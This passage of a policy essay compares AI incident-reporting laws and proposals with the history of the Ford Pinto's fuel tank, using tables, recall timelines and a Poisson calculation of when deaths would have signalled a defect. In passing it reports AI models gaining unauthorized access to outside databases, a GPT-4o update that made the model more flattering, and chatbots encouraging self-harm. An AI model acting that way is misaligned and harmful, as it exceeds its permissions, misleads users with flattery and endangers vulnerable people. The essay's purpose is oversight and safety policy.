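The best argument for narrow duties is that everyone can understand and enforce them. A developer knows when someone has died but may not know whether a strange answer was a near miss. Broad duties also produce more reports than a small office can read, as NHTSA's screeners found. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

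A large number of reports can also mislead. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count depends on how often people notice and report a failure, how many people use the product, and how often it fails per use. They searched a public database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm. They found two records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The two records represented two conversations, but the 12 represented between about 10,000 and 110,000, because a few summarized many cases. Without usage figures, nobody could tell whether chatbots had become more dangerous or merely more popular. NHTSA has the same difficulty with its robotaxi crash reports, which leave out mileage.

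The argument for broad reporting duties is that a law requiring reports only after a death or a catastrophe produces evidence too late to help prevent the first one. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the EU's definition excludes many harms that any ordinary reader would call serious, and that the American laws are narrower still. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes the wider problem as an evidence dilemma, in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act early but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. The report treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, and concludes that California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

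The case for broad reporting duties is stronger, provided that the reports do not all take the same form. The worry about volume applies mainly to individual reports with short deadlines. A developer could send those only for deaths, serious injuries and a short list of dangerous events, such as a model entering another organization's systems. It could report everything else as quarterly counts, along with the number of conversations or tasks, so that officials could calculate rates. Carmakers have reported in roughly this way since 2003. GM's case shows that such data help only if the regulator has staff who can understand them, and none of the state laws guarantees that.

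Whether to keep reports confidential is a harder choice. Engineers will describe a near miss more frankly if the account stays private. But secrecy prevents outsiders from seeing the reports, including people like the state trooper in the Cobalt case, who was able to search other owners' complaints. Near misses probably need more secrecy than injuries do, but the three states treat all incident reports alike.

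The table compares the enacted rules and the proposals.

| Rule | What starts the duty or power | Deadline | Who receives the report | Penalty or power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Serious harm linked to a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority | Penalty set by each country |
| EU, Article 20 | Provider has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act | Immediately | Distributors and deployers; also authorities if there is a risk | Provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall; fine up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
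| EU, Article 79 | Authority has reason to think an AI system presents a risk | Up to 15 working days to obey an order | Company receives the order | Authority can order or impose a recall |
| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office, and national authorities as appropriate | Commission can require withdrawal or recall; fine up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
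| EU Product Liability Directive | Injured person makes a plausible claim | Set by the court | Claimant | Court presumes a defect if the company withholds evidence |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; no recall power |
| Illinois act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; no recall power |
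| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Serious safety incident, in the July version | Not yet law | Federal government | Government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Planned release of an advanced model | Approval before release | Commerce Department regulator | Government could refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Planned internal use or release | Testing before use | Evaluators inside the company | Government could block a release or order an emergency halt |
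| Adverse-event reporting (proposal) | Harm during use, whatever the cause | For lawmakers to set | Government | None proposed |
| Near-miss reporting (proposal) | Harm, or an event that nearly caused it | For lawmakers to set | Government | None proposed |
| Flaw reporting (proposal) | An outsider finds a flaw | For companies to agree | Developer and a central coordinating body | None; legal protection for the researcher |

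## Which reporting rules would have exposed the fuel tank sooner

A duty to report crash-test results would have exposed the Pinto's fuel tank first. Ford wrote up its wall test in November 1970, so NHTSA could have had the result by early December, six years and eight months before it opened a defect investigation. Rules on reporting deaths, claims and field complaints would have produced evidence starting in 1972 or 1973, but so little that NHTSA could reasonably have set it aside.

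All of these dates are counterfactual. They assume that each rule was in force when the Pinto went on sale and that Ford obeyed it.

### The Pinto's history under eight rules

| Rule | Earliest date | What NHTSA would have received | AI rule that contains it | What could have defeated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-impact standard | Launch under the 1969 proposal; January 1972 under the 1970 proposal | Notice of a noncompliance, unless Ford fixed the car first | None in force; the SAFE AI draft would set federal standards | Years of delay, or a test too mild to reveal the fault |
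| Report results of safety tests | December 7, 1970 | The wall test, with the torn filler pipe and the puncture | None; California's summaries of internal-use risk come closest | Ford could deny that the test was a failure |
| Report deaths and claims | August 29, 1972 | Notice of Lilly Gray's death, then later claims | EU Articles 73 and 55; the state laws only in narrow cases | Too few deaths to stand out |
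| Pass on field reports | 1973 | Accounts of Pintos burning after slow collisions | None; EU deployers must pass on serious incidents | Vague filing codes, or a screen based on frequency |
| Answer petitions within 120 days | August 28, 1974 | Nothing new from Ford | None; the states need not answer the public's reports | A refusal with reasons |
| Regulator's access to company records | Launch; in reality, December 26, 1974 | Whatever it asked for | EU Article 79 in part; evaluators under the SAFE AI draft | NHTSA had to open a case and know what to request |
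| Report the maker's own finding of a defect | June 1978 | A report disputing the defect | EU Article 20 and New York's law, both with a broader trigger | Ford never made the finding |
| Publish the reports | Soon after each report | Nothing extra, but outsiders could have added evidence | NHTSA's crash reports for driving software; not the state AI laws | Claims of confidentiality |

The December date allows Ford five working days from the end of November to report. The date of the first burn claim is uncertain, so the August 1972 date is based on the crash that killed Lilly Gray on May 28, 1972. It assumes that her family's lawyers notified Ford by the end of June and that Ford had 60 days from the end of the quarter to report, as carmakers do now. Ford may well have received earlier claims.

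### Crash tests and a standard

*1978* describes the confidential report on the wall test. With that report, NHTSA would have known how the fuel tank failed and could have repeated the test with one car and a wall.

Ford could have argued that it had nothing to report. It ran the test to develop a procedure, and Lee and Ermann found that some of its engineers thought the results were inconclusive. Others believed real collisions would rarely be as severe as backing into a wall. No rule yet defined failure, so an engineer could honestly have told NHTSA that the car had not failed.

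NHTSA's proposal of August 1970 called for a wall test at 20 mph, and Ford's car hit the wall at 21 or 21.5 mph. A rule that required Ford to report only failures at or below the proposed speed would therefore have missed this result. A better rule would have required Ford to report every test result for a car already on sale, including passes, with the speed and the amount of fuel lost. Passes would have been useful because a Pinto with two added steel members did not leak at 20 mph.

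According to Schwartz, Ford officials decided in October 1971 to wait for NHTSA to settle its position on the standard before adding any of the tested improvements to current Pintos. If NHTSA had seen the test results, it would have known that its own indecision was delaying a repair.

The two proposed standards would have had quite different effects. The 1969 proposal called for a crash test with a moving barrier at 20 mph, and Ford publicly supported it. A prototype with the Pinto's mechanical parts leaked too much fuel in a similar test at 21 mph, so Ford would probably have had to improve the car before launch. But Ford later adopted the same 20 mph target for its 1973 models, and NHTSA still found those cars defective in 1978. The 1969 standard might have given buyers in 1970 something like the 1973 car, and let Ford cite compliance with a federal standard in its defense.

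The 1970 proposal was tougher. An impact at 20 mph has only about 9% less energy than one at 21, so the production Pinto would probably have failed. Ford would then have had to strengthen cars built from January 1972, but not those already on the road. Assuming even production through the 1972 model year, this would have covered about 1.9 million of the 2.4 million Pintos, including station wagons, that Ford built for the 1971 to 1976 model years.

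AI developers do not have to pass an equivalent test. California requires large developers to provide risk summaries, but these can leave out the result an outsider would most want to see. If Ford had summarized its fuel-tank testing in 1970, it could truthfully have written only that it was developing a procedure.

### Deaths, claims and field reports

If a rule had required Ford to report deaths and claims, nobody there would have had to decide whether the tank was defective. The rule would also have covered cases that Ford settled. Mother Jones reported that by 1977 the company had paid millions of dollars to settle damage suits out of court. Each settlement could keep a burn case out of a public trial, but under a rule like today's early-warning system, Ford would have had to report the claim to NHTSA before anyone negotiated.

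Field reports would have shown that the collisions seemed very slow, a detail that a claim might have left out. From 1973, Ford's representatives wrote of Pintos "lighting up" after such collisions. Gioia remembered that there were very few of these reports, so an NHTSA screener who looked for frequency would probably have responded as Gioia did. But if the agency had received both the reports and the crash test, it could have compared them.

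### How many deaths would have been enough

A simple calculation shows how slowly deaths would have revealed the fault. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing a certain number of rare, independent events when the average number is known. If the expected number of deaths is λ, the chance of seeing k or more is

P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^i / i!, summed from i = 0 to k − 1.

The calculation uses these numbers:

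- **Overall death rate:** 310 deaths per million Pintos a year. This is Schwartz's figure, and the unit is assumed.
- **Share from rear-impact fires:** 0.6% of fatal accidents, from Schwartz's shares for cars in general. Applying it to deaths, and to small cars comparable to the Pinto, is an assumption.
- **Use:** car-years estimated from production, assuming even sales within each model year and no scrapped cars.
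- **Alarm level:** a count so high that chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. This level is assumed.

An ordinary small car would then have had 310 × 0.006 = 1.86 deaths in rear-impact fires per million car-years.

| Period | Car-years (estimated) | Deaths expected | Deaths needed for an alarm | Deaths known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to April 1974 | 2.8 million | 5.2 | 10 | 3, in the petition |
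| Launch to end of 1974 | 4.2 million | 7.8 | 14 | About 10 |
| January 1975 to mid-1977 | 5.7 million | 10.6 | 17 | 17 |
| Launch to mid-1977 | 9.9 million | 18.4 | 27 | 27 |

The three deaths in the petition were fewer than an ordinary car model would have had by then. They were only the cases that lawyers had passed to the Center for Auto Safety, so the true number was probably higher, but NHTSA had no statistical reason to single out the Pinto in 1974. On these assumptions, the count did not reach the alarm level until about mid-1977, when NHTSA was about to open its case for other reasons.

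The number of known deaths equals the alarm level by coincidence, and small changes in the assumptions would change the result. If comparable small cars had 50% more of these deaths than the average share implies (another assumption), the expected number for the third period would be 15.9, and a count of 17 or more would occur by chance about 40% of the time. This fits Schwartz's view that the Pinto was only somewhat worse than the average subcompact in rear-impact fires.

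NHTSA would also have needed a stricter alarm if it had watched every model, because a 5% alarm would go off by chance for up to five of every 100 ordinary models, on average. A 1% alarm would have gone off for the Pinto at 20 deaths in the third period instead of 17.

Suppose instead that the tank doubled the death rate, to 3.72 per million car-years. NHTSA would have needed about 4.9 million car-years of data to have an 80% chance of setting off the 5% alarm. Pinto owners reached that total around spring 1975. By then, about 18 people would have died in rear-impact fires, roughly half of them because of the tank. This assumes complete records, but the national database of fatal accidents began only in 1975.

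Counting leaks as well as deaths would have produced evidence faster. In 1970, A. W. Siegel and A. M. Nahum reported that about one in 24 of the collisions they studied around Los Angeles caused a fuel leak or a fire. Those collisions may have been more severe than average, but most leaks evidently did not burn anyone. A record of leaks by car model could have given NHTSA many times more cases to compare. This is the best statistical argument for reporting near misses, including those involving AI.

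### From disclosure to repair

After disclosure, the cars would still have had to be recalled and repaired. NHTSA opened its case in 1977. Ford announced the recall 302 days later, in 1978, and owners could first arrange a repair 94 days after that. The following dates assume that NHTSA opened a case on the day it received the evidence and that the recall and repairs then took as long as they did in 1977 and 1978.

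| Evidence | Date of disclosure or answer | Recall at the 1977–78 pace | First repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's wall test | December 7, 1970 | October 5, 1971 | January 7, 1972 |
| A burn claim | August 29, 1972 | June 27, 1973 | September 29, 1973 |
| The petition | August 28, 1974 | June 26, 1975 | September 28, 1975 |
| What happened | August 1977 | June 9, 1978 | September 11, 1978 |

On the first timetable, repairs would have begun more than four months before the crash that killed Lilly Gray. That timetable is optimistic, because NHTSA had weaker powers in 1970 than in 1977 and Ford did not yet face a public scandal. In November 1970, GM refused to notify owners about its truck wheels, and the case was still in court in 1975. If Ford had fought as hard over the fuel tank, a report in 1970 might not have led to a recall much before 1976.

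NHTSA's record is another reason to doubt that a reporting rule would have exposed the tank sooner. The film of a Datsun tearing open a Pinto's tank came up at a 1973 House hearing, and the agency opened no investigation. A test at 21 mph would have been more alarming than one at 38.5 mph, but someone at NHTSA would still have had to pursue it.

A deadline for answering petitions addresses this kind of inaction. If the 120-day limit had applied in April 1974, NHTSA would have had to answer by late August. It would probably have refused, since three deaths were few and it could not subpoena Ford's files. But the Center would have learned from a published refusal what evidence was missing. The Center could also have filed again once the limit took effect on December 26, 1974, and NHTSA would have had to answer by April 25, 1975, but the Center did not resubmit its petition until 1977.

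NHTSA also gained subpoena power in December 1974, but it did not investigate the tank for more than two and a half years. In an investigation, it could have used that power to request Ford's crash tests together with its studies of possible remedies. A power to inspect records works best alongside another rule that gives officials a reason to use it.

Publication would have helped most if Ford had also been required to report its tests. The Center's petition described a handful of deaths and alleged a weak design. If the results of Ford's wall test had been public, the Center could have attached them, giving NHTSA evidence of a severe hazard with a traceable cause. Lawyers separately preparing burn cases could also have found the results without waiting for a court to order Ford to produce them.

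The rule that governed the Pinto would have exposed the fuel tank last. Even in 1978, Ford attributed the finding of a defect to NHTSA. Its letter to owners, which is among the recall papers that NHTSA (2011) placed in a public file, offered the new parts "in response to the Administration's determination". Ford's bulletin to dealers cited customers' concern after adverse publicity as a reason to hurry.

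The EU's phrase "has reason to consider" would have improved on this rule. A regulator could have argued that Ford had such a reason once its recall office saw the crash tests, several years before 1978. But the regulator would first have had to learn that the office had seen them.

### The costs of broad reporting

Each of these rules creates work, and much of it may fall on an understaffed regulator. For years, NHTSA received reports describing GM's faulty ignition switch among thousands of others and failed to connect them. AI systems could generate far more reports. Sidhu and colleagues describe how developers check conversations with automatic filters, examine the flagged ones with slower classifiers, and later search stored records for anything the filters missed. People then have to separate real incidents from false alarms. An agency that received every alert would have to repeat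 this work with less information.

Sorting incident reports by severity is the obvious remedy. Ziosi and her co-authors list how to sort incident information among the choices California must make early in carrying out SB 53. The law should name the most urgent events in advance. Otherwise, a developer would have to judge an event serious before reporting it, and the record of Ford's recall office shows how that judgment can go wrong.

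Requiring test results need not give a regulator much more to read. Mother Jones counted eleven crash tests before the Pinto went into production, and one engineer could have read the reports on all of them. An AI developer may run thousands of automated tests on each version, so a regulator would want a table of standard results, with full reports only for the worst results.

The fear that companies will test less is harder to answer, because a company that must report every result can avoid bad news by running fewer tests. Companies still have to test products to make them work, and Ford's behavior is partial evidence against the fear. According to Schwartz, Ford increased its crash testing after August 1970 to respond to NHTSA's proposed standard. But Ford did not expect to report the results, so this does not show what it would have done under a reporting rule. Requiring a minimum set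 of tests would limit the temptation to test less.

There is better evidence that companies change what they write. GM trained engineers to avoid words such as "defect" and "safety", and some carmakers described possible fires as a "strange odor". Standard fields help because a developer can soften a paragraph more easily than a number. With such fields, Ford could have called its wall test inconclusive, but it would still have had to enter the test speed of 21 mph and the amount of fuel lost.

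Developers may report more candidly if reporting gives them some protection from penalties. American pilots get such protection when they report their own mistakes to NASA, and an AI law could offer it for near misses that a developer reports promptly. The protection should cover the act of reporting but leave the underlying documents available to courts. Ford's crash tests helped persuade the Grimshaw jury, and the California Court of Appeals relied on them in upholding the award. If a rule had barred courts from using any test a company had sent to NHTSA, Ford could have kept the most damaging evidence out of court by reporting it.

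Publication can also help attackers. This was hardly a danger with the Pinto, because nobody could do much harm by knowing that its tank was weak. But a detailed account of how someone got around a chatbot's safeguards can work as instructions. Ziosi and her co-authors note that models have already found previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, so a careless report about such an incident could expose the victim again.

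Software companies already handle this danger by telling the affected company first and publishing the details after a repair, as OpenAI did when it told JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's product. An AI regulator could publish the type of failure, the version and the severity at once, and withhold the method for a fixed period. Hugging Face did something similar when it gave early public notice of the July 2026 intrusion. SB 53 allows permanent secrecy, which is more than this danger requires.

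Finally, reports on AI can reveal private information about its users. Crash records also contain some personal information, but a conversation with an AI may include someone's medical history or suicidal thoughts. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names does not always prevent identification. Developers should therefore report counts by default, and regulators should see transcripts only when investigating a particular failure.

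### Where the comparison with cars fails

The death calculation for the Pinto was possible because Ford's production figures show roughly how many cars were on the road. Outsiders seldom have such figures for AI. Mengesha and colleagues suggest ways to estimate use from partial sources, such as combining census figures with surveys. They grade the results by quality, with direct measurements, such as vehicle crash filings, ranked highest. They recommend giving no estimate when experts' plausible range for a number spans more than a factor of 100.

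Estimates of the number of harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm in 2025, based on a public incident database, are only lower bounds, and the highest is 11 times the lowest. Nobody could detect a doubling of the harm from such a count, and the Pinto result changed completely when one assumption changed by 50%. Developers could easily fix half of the problem by reporting how many conversations their systems handle, which they already know. Counting the harmful ones is harder, because someone has to define harm and search for it.

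It is also unclear what counts as one AI incident. Each Pinto fire was a separate event with a place and a date. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs across many users, or across many products built on one model, should count as one incident or many. The evidence may be scattered among the developer, a cloud provider and the companies that build on the model, whereas Ford's dealers and representatives all reported to Ford.

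AI systems change much faster than cars did. Ford sold the Pinto with essentially the same unprotected tank for six model years, so deaths in 1972 and 1976 were evidence about one design. An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o more flattering was in general use for about four days in April 2025. On the carmakers' quarterly schedule, a report covering those days would have been due on August 29, four months after OpenAI withdrew the update. Reports on AI need to identify the exact version, and developers need to keep a copy of it, because it may otherwise no longer exist when investigators want to study it.

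Even a tester with the right version may not be able to reproduce a failure on demand. Another Pinto backed into a wall at 21 mph would very probably have leaked, but a chatbot can answer the same question well many times and then badly. Suppose, for illustration, it gives a dangerous reply in one conversation out of 1,000. A tester who ran 100 conversations would miss the fault about 90% of the time, and would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A developer that reported a clean test would have to state how many times it ran the test, because 100 good answers would be weak evidence about a product with millions of users.

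Ford took a model year to put about 350,000 Pintos on the road, so an early report could have protected people who had not yet bought one. A faulty AI update can reach hundreds of millions of people within days, so a report due within 15 days or a quarter may come after most of the harm. A repair can spread just as quickly, but the most useful warning may be one that reaches the developer's managers before they release the update.

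Developers that publish their models' weights lose that advantage. Ford could use state registration records to find people who had bought a Pinto second-hand. A developer may not know who has downloaded its model, and someone who hears about a fault can keep using the old copy. For these models, a duty to report test results would have to apply before the developer publishes the weights.
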